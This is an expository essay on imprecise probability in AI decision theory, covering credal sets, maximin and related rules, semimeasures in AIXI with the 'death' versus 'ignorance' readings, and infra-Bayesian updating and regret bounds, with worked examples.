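A coin of unknown bias illustrates the case for using a set of probabilities. Before the first toss, a person might give heads a probability of 1/2. If she then watches a thousand tosses and half of them land heads, she still gives the next toss 1/2, so the number doesn't reflect how much she has learned about the coin. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common criticism of standard Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian can reply that what she learned is reflected in her beliefs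 about the bias, which were spread out at first and are now concentrated near 1/2. But she had to start from some precise spread, with no evidence for that one over others. With a set of probabilities, she can start with a wide range for heads, say 0.1 to 0.9, and narrow it as the tosses come in.

### Credal sets and their bounds

Theorists usually assume that a credal set includes its own boundary and that it is convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The lower expectation of an option is the smallest expected value that any member gives it:

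E̲(f) = min Σ P(w) × f(w)

The minimum runs over the distributions P in the set, and f(w) is the option's value in world w. The upper expectation takes the maximum instead. Suppose the conservation assistant can establish only that the chance of a wet climate is between 0.25 and 0.75. An option worth 1 in a wet climate and 0 in a dry one then has a lower expectation of 0.25 and an upper expectation of 0.75.

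Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, follows the statistician Peter Walley in treating an option's lower and upper expectations as prices. The lower expectation is the most the agent would pay for the option, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which it would sell. At prices in between, the agent neither buys nor sells. If the set contains a single distribution, the two prices are equal and the agent maximises expected utility as usual. If it contains every distribution, the lower expectation is the option's worst possible payoff.

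Lower expectations don't add up as ordinary expectations do. Let f yield 1 in a wet climate and 0 in a dry one, and let g yield the reverse. Each has a lower expectation of 0.25, but someone who holds both is certain to get 1.

An agent could avoid this by arbitrarily picking one distribution from the set, but its choice may then depend on which one it picked. Troffaes gives an example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet is best if the chance is below 2/5, another if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and a third if it is above 2/3.

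### Three rules on one table

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare three decision rules on a small example. With wet and dry climates as its two states, the example adds a safe option h to f and g:

| Option | Pays if wet | Pays if dry | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
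| g | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under maximin, the agent takes the option with the highest lower expectation. Here that is h, at 0.4.

E-admissibility allows any option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. If the chance of a wet climate is p, f is worth p and g is worth 1 − p. One of them is always worth at least 0.5, so h is never the best option and the agent may choose only f or g.

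Maximality excludes an option only if some single alternative is better under every distribution in the set. At p = 0.3, h beats f, and at p = 0.7, h beats g, so neither f nor g is always better than h. Option h is not always better than either of them, and all three options remain.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) attributes maximin in this form to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, maximality to Walley, and E-admissibility to Isaac Levi. It also notes that all three rules average over the chances the agent knows, so an agent using them may accept a known but severe risk.

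Maximality and E-admissibility can both leave several options open, whereas maximin usually selects one, even when the agent is completely ignorant. Troffaes sees an advantage in the first two because narrowing the credal set never leaves the agent with more options. But an agent that has to act needs another way to choose among them. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that such rules give a decision a single value only with an extra convention for selecting among the remaining options. Levi's own theory then applies other tests, such as how secure each remaining option is. An agent that serves a user could also ask her.

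The rules disagree about h only if the agent cannot randomise. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between f and g, its expected payoff is 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. This is better than h's 0.4 under every distribution, so with the toss available, maximality excludes h as well, and maximin also favours the toss. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when the agent can mix its options freely and the credal set includes its boundary.

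The coin toss also shows how maximin violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's second axiom. A maximin agent is indifferent between f and g because both have a lower expectation of 0.25. The axiom requires it to stay indifferent if a coin toss decides whether each is replaced with g. But replacing f with g half the time gives a lower expectation of 0.5, while replacing g with g leaves it at 0.25.

E-admissibility satisfies a form of this axiom, but it doesn't rank options. If only f and h are available, h is best whenever p is below 0.4, so the agent may choose it. Adding g rules out h, even though f and h haven't changed.

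Schervish and colleagues also prove that none of the three rules exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss. A bet is favourable if the agent would definitely take it over no bet at all. Every distribution in the credal set gives each favourable bet, and therefore any finite collection of them, a positive expected value. A collection that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value, so no collection of favourable bets can do this. This protects an agent making a single round of choices. When choices come one after another, a maximin agent can make a plan and later want to abandon it, and the Carnegie Mellon statistician Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against maximin for this reason.

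A simpler rule compares options by their bounds alone and discards an option only when its upper expectation is below another's lower expectation. Troffaes calls this interval dominance and recommends it as a quick first filter, but it can fail to discard an option that is clearly worse than another. Suppose a fourth option paid 0.1 more than f in either climate. Its expected value would lie between 0.35 and 0.85, which overlaps f's range of 0.25 to 0.75, so the rule would keep f even though the fourth option is better at every value of p.

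### What a wide set costs

Wide credal sets can make an agent slow to learn. Radzvilas and colleagues study this with simulated players who bet on a coin of unknown bias. Each game has five tosses, and the players may bet on the last one or abstain. They play 1,000 games and keep their observations from one game to the next. The benchmark is a standard Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, under which every bias is equally likely.

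In earlier work with this game, the researchers found that players with wider credal sets learned more slowly and made worse bets than the benchmark player. Some probability functions in a wide set strongly favor heads or tails, and it takes many tosses to correct them. No decision rule the researchers tried removed the disadvantage, and some made it worse. In the 2024 study, they replaced Bayesian updating with a rule from Dempster–Shafer theory, which also represents uncertainty without exact probabilities. The bounds from that rule are always at least as tight as those from Bayesian updating, but the disadvantage remained.

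The game suits the benchmark player because it repeats the same kind of question and the data are reliable. The researchers also expect all the players' decisions to converge in the long run. The conservation assistant has only one decision to make and no series of past cases, so we can learn less about it from the results.

### The random-program button

The three rules also apply when the missing facts are logical. In the earlier example, a random program may press a button, and the chance of a press is the uncomputable number Ω. Suppose the programs that have halted so far have a total weight of 0.41, and the agent has proved that programs with a total weight of 0.2 never halt. Ω is a single number, but the agent can conclude only that it lies between 0.41 and 0.8.

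If the alternative is worth exactly 0.6, a maximin agent takes the 0.6, while the other two rules allow either choice. Since the lower bound rises towards Ω, a maximin agent that keeps reconsidering will eventually switch to the random program if Ω is above 0.6, and never will if Ω is below it. It therefore settles on the better option, though it may never be able to tell that it has. If it must choose today, it may take the 0.6 even though the random program is worth more.

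### Why AIXI's probabilities don't add up

AIXI's prior has a similar gap between lower bounds and true probabilities. AIXI takes an action each day and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Later rewards count for less, which keeps their total finite. The prior is a mixture of programs that give probabilities for the next percept, based on everything that has happened so far.

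Some of these programs stop predicting. For example, a program might give probabilities for the first ten percepts and then run forever without producing another. To exclude such programs, AIXI's designer would have to know which programs keep predicting, and no algorithm can determine this, by the same argument as for the halting problem. But an algorithm can list all the programs, including those that stop predicting. Wyeth and Hutter conclude in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the mixture has to include them all for an algorithm to be able to approximate it from below.

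The mixture is therefore a semimeasure, a probability-like assignment whose parts may add up to less than the whole. Write ν(x) for the probability that the history begins with x. For a semimeasure,

ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa)

where the sum runs over every symbol a that could come next. The difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at x. In a simple example from Wyeth and Hutter, there is a 1/2 chance that the sequence ends before its first digit and a 1/2 chance that it continues forever with fair coin tosses. A first digit of 0 then has a probability of 1/4, and so does a first digit of 1. The remaining 1/2 is the semimeasure loss at the start.

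One remedy is to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, which would give each digit a probability of 1/2 here. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a method, which in effect ignores the programs that have stopped. But Wyeth and Hutter see no standard way to redistribute the missing probability, and the rescaled probabilities are generally no longer lower semicomputable.

### Reading the loss as death

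If the probabilities of all possible percepts add up to 0.9, the other 0.1 could be the chance that no percept arrives. An agent that receives no more percepts can't act again, so *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this missing probability, called the semimeasure loss, as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. The paper proves that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever.

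Nobody chose that value of 0 deliberately, and it has strange consequences. In ordinary decision theory, subtracting the same amount from every daily reward doesn't change the agent's choices, because all infinite histories lose the same total. But a history that ends early loses less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome. Subtracting 2 from each reward makes them all negative, so death becomes the best outcome. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards can't be negative, as long as some other action has a positive value. When all rewards are negative, the agent seeks certain death if it can.

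They also show that AIXI becomes increasingly confident that it will survive. Hypotheses that predicted its death lose weight each day it lives, so its estimated chance of dying next goes to 0, whatever the true chance is. It can still believe that some action it never takes would kill it.

For an agent that acts on a user's behalf, the value of 0 is hard to defend. If someone switches off the conservation assistant, the otters may live on, and the user cares about them as much as before. Wyeth and Hutter's general framework allows each finite history to have whatever value the user assigns to it. But Wyeth, in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, doubts that anyone has justified the death reading. When a program stops predicting, this may mean only that it is no longer useful as a predictor.

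### Reading the loss as ignorance

On the alternative reading, something will happen next, but the agent has no idea what. Wyeth and Hutter turn a semimeasure ν into a credal set called its core, which contains every proper probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does. Informally, a distribution in the core can spread the missing probability in any way over the histories that continue from the point where it went missing. In the coin example, a distribution can give all of the missing 1/2 to histories that begin with 0, give it all to histories that begin with 1, or split it between them. The probability of a first digit of 0 therefore ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, as does the chance of a wet climate in the table.

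The agent then needs a way to calculate expected utilities from ν. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a utility function f that is never negative, it is

∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

Here ν(f ≥ b) is the probability ν assigns to the set of histories whose utility is at least b. The integral adds up these probabilities over every b. For a proper probability distribution, it equals the ordinary expected value.

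Suppose a history in the coin example has a utility of 2 if it begins with 1 and a utility of 1 if it begins with 0. Every infinite history has a utility of at least 1, and ν gives the set of all histories a probability of 1, so the levels from 0 to 1 contribute 1. Only histories that begin with 1 reach the levels from 1 to 2, and ν gives them a probability of 1/4. The Choquet integral is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25.

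The credal set gives the same figure. The least favourable distribution assigns all the missing probability to histories that begin with 0, so the expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.25. Results of Gilboa and Schmeidler imply that, for bounded utilities and semimeasures of this kind, the Choquet integral always equals the minimum expected utility over the core, so an agent that maximises the integral is following the maximin rule. Under the death reading, with death valued at 0, the expected utility would be only 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.75.

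Wyeth and Hutter's Lemma 12 gives a third way to calculate the Choquet integral, as an ordinary expected value. This calculation treats the semimeasure loss as a real chance that the history ends, and assigns each history that ends the lowest utility that any continuation of it could have had. If rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 every day. The death reading also assumes this, so the two readings then give every policy the same value.

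### The perilous environment

The readings give different results in an example that Wyeth and Hutter call the perilous environment. Each day the agent takes action 1, which earns a reward of 1, or action 2, which earns a reward of 2. Each time it takes action 2, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. The reward on day t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ, so the weights add up to 1.

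An agent that always takes action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has a 1/2ᵗ chance of still receiving rewards on day t. On the death reading, this risky policy is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3

so the agent should play safe.

Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives the risky policy more than 2/3, because a reward of 0 isn't possible in this environment, but they don't state its value. It can be calculated from Lemma 12. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation of a history that ends is a reward of 1 on every later day. With the risky policy, the chance that exactly t rewards arrive before the end is 1/2^(t+1). The totals for the first few cases are:

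| Rewards received | Probability | Total on the death reading | Total on the ignorance reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1.75 | 1.875 |

In general, the total on the ignorance reading is 2 − 1/2ᵗ, and the expected value is

Σ (1/2^(t+1)) × (2 − 1/2ᵗ) = 2 − 2/3 = 4/3

where t runs from 0 upwards. As a check, the risky policy is certain of at least 1 every day, worth 1 in total, and it earns an extra 1 on each day it survives, worth 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 1/3.

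The safe policy is still worth 1, since it never loses any probability, so changing the interpretation of the missing half reverses the agent's choice. This reversal happens only because the list of possible rewards excludes 0. If the list included 0, the risky policy would be worth 2/3 on both readings, even if this environment never gave a reward of 0. A pessimistic agent's choice can therefore depend on a reward that never occurs, just because its designer listed it as possible.

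### When an algorithm can approximate the value

Treating the missing probability pessimistically has a computational advantage. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a utility function is continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative, and the semimeasure for a policy is lower semicomputable, then the policy's Choquet value is lower semicomputable. The same holds for the value of the best policy if the environment is lower semicomputable.

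The proof assigns each finite record the worst utility it could still lead to. This value never falls as the record gets longer, and by continuity it approaches the utility of the complete history. The algorithm also approximates the semimeasure's probabilities from below. It assigns the worst possible utility to any probability it hasn't yet found, so finding more never lowers the estimate. The algorithm runs this calculation for many policies in parallel and keeps the highest estimate to approximate the value of the best policy.

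The death reading doesn't always have this advantage. Suppose every reward is −1 or 0. An algorithm that has found only part of the agent's chance of surviving the first day counts the rest as death, worth 0. When it finds more of that chance, it has to include more days whose reward may be −1, so its estimate falls. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that values on the death reading can't always be written as Choquet integrals and need not be lower semicomputable.

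The theorem doesn't cover the user in the button problem, because her utility function isn't continuous. This matters little when evaluating a fixed policy. For example, the policy of letting a random program control the button has value Ω, which is still lower semicomputable. But without continuity there may be no best policy. If the first press earns 1 − 1/t on day t, for instance, pressing a day later always earns more.

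The theorem also doesn't by itself give a better approximation of AIXI. The limit-computable approximations that Leike and Hutter found need only limit-computable values, and lower bounds on the values of two actions don't show which action has the higher value. Bayesian updating also often destroys lower semicomputability, because it divides one approximated number by another. The theorem may still help prove that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, converges to AIXI.

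The way histories that end are handled can make approximation easier or harder. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Jan Leike, compares the usual value function, which counts the rewards received before a history ends, with a second that in effect assumes the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter's approximations rely on the usual function. With the second, even a near-optimal version of AIXI has to solve problems that are not limit-computable.

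### Whether ignorance justifies pessimism

The core describes what the agent doesn't know, but it doesn't require the agent to expect the worst. Wyeth and Hutter say that treating semimeasures as imprecise probabilities doesn't inherently justify pessimism, and that one might instead look for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities.

In the perilous environment with 0 added to the possible rewards, the risky policy could be worth from 2/3, if the missing rewards are all 0, to 2, if they are all 2. The safe policy is worth exactly 1. A maximin agent chooses the safe policy, but maximality and E-admissibility allow either. Rescaling would leave out the chance of an ending and value the risky policy at 2. All three decision rules use the same credal set, so the argument for caution has to rest on something other than that set, such as the user's own attitude to risk.

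In his post about the paper, Wyeth is a little more favourable to pessimism. He counts the improved computability as one line of evidence that pessimism is a natural response to ignorance, but says the implications for rationality need more study. But a value that is easier to approximate isn't necessarily the one a user would want an agent to maximise. Wyeth also says any application to AI safety would come much later.

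### A prior with no missing probability

AIXI may not need a semimeasure. *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, which Wyeth posted in August 2026, describes a limit-computable mixture of all computable probability distributions that is itself a proper distribution. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that this was impossible. Wyeth worked out the algorithm with Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. He warns that the post isn't peer-reviewed and may contain errors.

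No algorithm can pick out the programs that compute proper distributions, so Wyeth's method repairs every program. It treats a program's output as a series of constraints, such as "the first digit is 0 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4". It adds these one at a time, checking that some proper distribution still satisfies them all. If the program computes a proper distribution, the constraints eventually determine it, and the repair changes nothing. If the program produces contradictory constraints or stops producing output, the method keeps only finitely many constraints, and a fixed rule chooses a proper distribution that satisfies them. The mixture is a weighted average of the repaired distributions. An algorithm can't approximate it from below, because a late constraint may raise or lower the probabilities in a repaired distribution.

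Wyeth argues that this loss matters little because an agent predicts with updated probabilities, which are only limit-computable for Solomonoff's mixture too. Both mixtures eventually predict about as well as any computable method, although Solomonoff's does better on some infinite sequences. With the new mixture, a designer wouldn't have to decide whether missing probability means death or ignorance. But an environment that can end, like the perilous one, would need an explicit final state, and someone would have to decide what that state is worth to the user.

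## Infra-Bayesian decision-making

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe. They introduced it in the 2020 post *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, where Appel wrote under the online name Diffractor.

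A learning problem is realizable if one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. In a realizable problem, a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to those of the correct hypothesis. AIXI gets this guarantee by considering every computable environment, which takes unlimited computing power. An agent on a real computer can use only hypotheses that take little computation, while its world contains the agent itself and many other things at least as complicated. The difficulty is especially clear when two agents try to predict each other. If Alice simulates Bob, and the simulated Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends.

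If none of the agent's hypotheses is true, the Bayesian guarantee does not apply, and the agent may become confident of something false. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy describes Bayesian agents as dogmatic about the world's complexity. All their hypotheses are easy to compute, so they assign probability 1 to the world being easy to compute.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, but no algorithm can compute the odd-numbered bits. An agent can't learn the whole sequence, but it could learn the rule for the even-numbered bits and benefit from it.

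A single distribution can't express only the rule that every even bit is 0, because it must also assign probabilities to the odd bits. Treating them as fair coin tosses, for example, implies that about half of them will be 0, and the agent has no grounds for believing that. Kosoy instead uses the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to every even bit being 0. This set includes every possible distribution over the odd bits. It is convex, because any mixture of its members also gives probability 1 to every even bit being 0.

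Bayesian methods can sometimes handle sequences that are only partly computable. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy mentions a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who showed that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict a computable part of a sequence even when the rest is uncomputable. But their result covers only parts that follow a deterministic rule, and Solomonoff induction is itself uncomputable.

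The same approach lets an agent use a simplified model without believing every detail of it. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how to merge many detailed states of an environment into a few coarse ones, with a credal set for each transition between them. For example, the conservation assistant could use a model that tracks only whether the river is healthy. Its guarantees would hold for the real river as long as the credal sets were wide enough to include the full model's behavior.

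An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses of this kind. It values an option f at

E̲(f) = Σ ζᵢ × E̲ᵢ(f)

where ζᵢ is the prior probability of hypothesis i, and E̲ᵢ(f) is the option's lower expectation under that hypothesis. The agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis but takes an ordinary average across them.

Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to "every even bit is 0" and 1/2 to "every bit is a fair coin toss". A bet that pays 1 if the next even bit is 0 is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The same bet on the next odd bit is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An agent that assumed the worst about everything would value both bets at 0 and prefer any sure payment to either bet. If the infra-Bayesian agent checks ten even bits and all are 0, it lowers the probability of the coin-toss hypothesis to 1/1,025 and values the bet on the next even bit at almost 1.

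### Infradistributions

Credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses a complete policy at the start and then follows it, but an agent that revises its beliefs as it goes also needs an update rule. If it updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, it may abandon its plan after an observation that the plan already allowed for. Kosoy and Appel wanted a dynamically consistent rule, meaning one that keeps the agent's later preferences in agreement with its original plan.

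They achieved this by replacing each distribution with a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a measure. It gives weights to worlds as a distribution does, but the weights don't have to add up to 1. The second part, b, is a constant that the agent adds to the value of every option. An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of such pairs, and its expectation is

E̲(f) = min [m(f) + b]

where m(f) = Σ m(w) × f(w), and the minimum runs over the pairs in the set. The expectation must also give a certain payoff of 0 the value 0 and a certain payoff of 1 the value 1. (The full definition adds some technical conditions.) A credal set is the special case in which every b is 0 and every m is a probability distribution.

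Kosoy told Filan that she finds an equivalent description more elegant. In it, an infradistribution is a rule that assigns an expected value to every payoff function, without mentioning distributions. For ordinary probabilities, this rule is linear. For an infradistribution, it only has to be monotonic (raising payoffs never lowers the value) and concave (a half-and-half mixture of two options is worth at least the average of their values). For example, the climate bets f and g each have a lower expectation of 0.25, but a mixture of half of each is worth 0.5.

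### Updating on Ellsberg's urn

A puzzle from the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows why the constant b is necessary. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random. The agent can choose a bet that pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow, or one that pays 1 if it is red or yellow.

The first bet wins with probability 2/3, whatever the proportion. The second wins with probability 1/3 if there are no yellow balls, and a higher probability otherwise. Their lower expectations are 2/3 and 1/3, so a maximin agent chooses "black or yellow".

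Suppose someone looks at the ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets the agent switch. The first bet can now win only on black and the second only on red. If the urn contains k black balls, Bayes' rule gives black a probability of k/(30 + k), which ranges from 0 to 2/3, so the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. An agent that updates each distribution separately compares worst cases of 0 and 1/3, so it switches to the second bet.

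This defeats the agent's plan. If it starts with "black or yellow" and switches whenever the ball isn't yellow, it wins on yellow and red and loses on black, just as if it had chosen "red or yellow" at the start. Switching therefore reduces its guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping track of what the excluded outcome would have paid. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use the rule in a working program. After the agent learns that the true world is in a set L, each pair changes as follows:

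- m keeps its weights on the worlds in L and gives 0 to all others.
- b increases by Σ m(w) × g(w), where w runs over the worlds outside L and g(w) is what the agent would have received in w.

The agent then rescales the results, if necessary, so that guaranteed payoffs of 0 and 1 again have the values 0 and 1. The update keeps straight lines straight, so Aryal and colleagues' program only has to track the corners of the set, and in the urn example there are two. If all 60 uncertain balls are black, the updated weights are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, and b is 0. If all 60 are yellow, the weights are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and b is 2/3, because both bets would have paid 1 on yellow.

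At the first corner, the bet that now needs black is worth 2/3 + 0 = 2/3. At the second, it is worth 0 + 2/3 = 2/3. The bet that needs red is worth 1/3 at the first corner and 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 at the second. No rescaling is necessary, and the lower expectations are the same as before the draw:

| Bet | Before the draw | After "not yellow", updating each distribution separately | After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian update |
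|---|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The 2/3 in the last column includes the constant b, which counts the cases where the ball would have been yellow and the first bet would have won, so it isn't a forecast that the ball is black. If the urn contained no black balls, the first bet would now be certain to lose, but the ball would have been yellow two times out of three.

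As a result, the agent's choice depends on something that can no longer happen. If both bets had paid nothing on yellow, b would be 0 at both corners, and the agent would prefer the bet on red both before and after the announcement. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) propose a rival rule, under which an option's value after an observation depends only on what it pays in the outcomes that are still possible. The agent may then care about when it learns things, even if the information doesn't affect the payoffs. Kosoy notes that her and Appel's rule is equivalent to one that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described in different mathematical language.

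Dynamic consistency also matters when something can predict the agent. Kosoy gave Filan the example of counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying gains $499,950 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, an agent that ignores the tails branch sees only a $100 loss and refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent still takes the tails branch into account and pays. To represent the predictor, Kosoy and Appel allow it to predict anything, but give infinite utility to any history in which it is wrong. The worst case never includes such a history, so the agent plans as if the predictions will be right.

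### Regret bounds

Theorists usually measure how well an agent learns by its regret, which is the reward it would have earned with the best policy for the true hypothesis, minus the reward it earned. But if a hypothesis is a set of distributions, it determines only how much a policy is guaranteed to earn on average. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, therefore measure regret against the highest average reward that any policy can guarantee under the true hypothesis.

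Their agent plays T rounds. In each round it takes an action, makes an observation and calculates a reward between 0 and 1 from the two. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set of distributions over observations to each action. The environment may use any distribution in the set and may choose a different one every round, depending on everything that has happened so far. Let V(M) be the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees under M. The regret is

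Reg(M) = max [T × V(M) − expected total reward]

where the maximum runs over all environments consistent with M. The true environment has to be consistent with at least one of the agent's hypotheses, but none of them has to describe it completely.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, one lever might give an average reward of at least 0.7 per round and another at least 0.8. An agent with low regret against both hypotheses has to average about 0.8 per round or more, even if it never learns anything else about the levers.

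Appel and Kosoy's algorithm makes predictions with a kind of betting market, an idea they took partly from work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions don't fit it. The total wealth of the bettors is fixed, so no bettor can profit forever, and the predictions come to fit every true hypothesis. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. Suppose the agent knows that pulling a lever gives a reward of at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 fits what the agent knows but is too high, so this bettor's trades push it down.

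To choose an action, the algorithm considers hypotheses that are hard to distinguish from the market's current predictions and looks for a way of randomising its actions that keeps regret low under all of them. Appel and Kosoy measure the best achievable result by a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), where ε sets how close to the predictions a hypothesis must be to count as hard to distinguish. They prove that

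Reg(M) ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total prediction error, α limits the total overestimate of rewards, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. With N hypotheses and finitely many observations, β is at most ln(2N/δ). If δ is 0.01, this bound is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million, so it grows slowly as hypotheses are added. If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term grows like √(βT). With a suitable δ, the other terms can also grow at about the rate of √T, so the average loss per round falls towards zero.

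In one application, each round is an episode of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions. The transition probabilities lie in unknown credal sets, and the expected total reward must stay within a limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Appel and Kosoy's bound for T episodes is H√(S³AT), while the best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). At a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only when there are enough episodes.

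Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below Tᵖ for any p less than 1. Their upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, and their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in the episodic problem.

### Traps and single decisions

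These results assume that a mistake in one round doesn't limit what the agent can achieve in later rounds. Suppose instead that one lever permanently protects the wetland, worth 1 a year, and another permanently drains it, worth 0. If the agent has one hypothesis for each possible matching of levers to outcomes, its regret over T years is at least T/2 under one of them. Choosing at random loses half the possible reward on average, and favouring one lever loses more if the other is the right one.

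A designer could combine the two hypotheses into a single credal set. That set would guarantee little or nothing, so the agent would have little or no regret against it but would be just as likely to drain the wetland. A regret bound is useful only if the guarantee it refers to is good enough for the user. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy treats traps as a separate problem and adds that they make planning harder, because even approximating the best policy for a given prior can be computationally intractable with only a few deterministic hypotheses.

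Learning can be slow even without traps. In another of Kosoy's examples, the agent has unlimited attempts to guess a password and earns a reward only when it enters the right one. A 30-bit password is easy to describe, but finding it takes about 500 million attempts on average. The agent's regret therefore can't depend only on how simple the true hypothesis is.

### Which utilities the theory allows

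The basic theory covers utility functions that are bounded and continuous. Because they are bounded, they can be rescaled to take values between 0 and 1. An extension also covers discontinuous functions, but some of the guarantees may then fail.

The button user's utility is bounded and lower semicontinuous, but discontinuous at the history in which nobody ever presses the button. Lower semicontinuity means that utility can jump up, but not down, in moving from a history to others arbitrarily close to it, so every credal set contains a distribution that is worst for her. The agent may still have no best policy, as in the earlier version, where a press on day t earns 1 − 1/t.

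Because credal sets must be closed, some beliefs about the button are also hard to express. Suppose a colleague promises to press it some day but gives no deadline. The promise is consistent with a first press on any day, however late. As that day gets later, the histories approach the one in which nobody ever presses, so closing the set adds that history, and the promise no longer guarantees a press. An agent that could press the button itself for a utility of 0.9 would do so rather than wait for a colleague's press worth 1, even if the colleague was completely reliable.

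With a deadline of a million days, the set is already closed, the promise is worth 1, and the agent waits. It would also wait if it assigned each day a definite probability and these added up to 1. The agent's own future presses don't cause this problem, because it compares complete policies, and a policy of never pressing is worth 0.

Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds guarantee little for this user, even if she accepts a deadline. Their agent receives a reward every round, but the button gives a total reward of at most 1, so a bound that grows like √T soon exceeds the most she could lose.

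### The objection to pessimism

Planning for the worst case can be a poor strategy when the worst case is unlikely. Aryal and colleagues tested infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents on a choice between two levers. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other gave the same reward with probability 0.3, but the agents didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, pulling the better lever could also bring a penalty of 1,000.

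The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had none and assumed the worse of the two cases. The table shows the results for agents that always took the option that looked best at the time, with regret measured against the best policy for the true world:

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
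| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The wrong prior was extreme, so the results don't show how the infra-Bayesian agent would compare with a Bayesian agent whose prior was only moderately wrong.

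In another of their experiments, the chances of winning could change every round, staying between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever because it guaranteed at least a 0.4 chance of winning, and would have continued even if the first had kept paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this behaviour by arguing that an adversary could make the first lever look attractive and then lower its payoff once the agent switched. This defence is weaker if the payoffs depend on something like the weather, which doesn't respond to the agent's choices.

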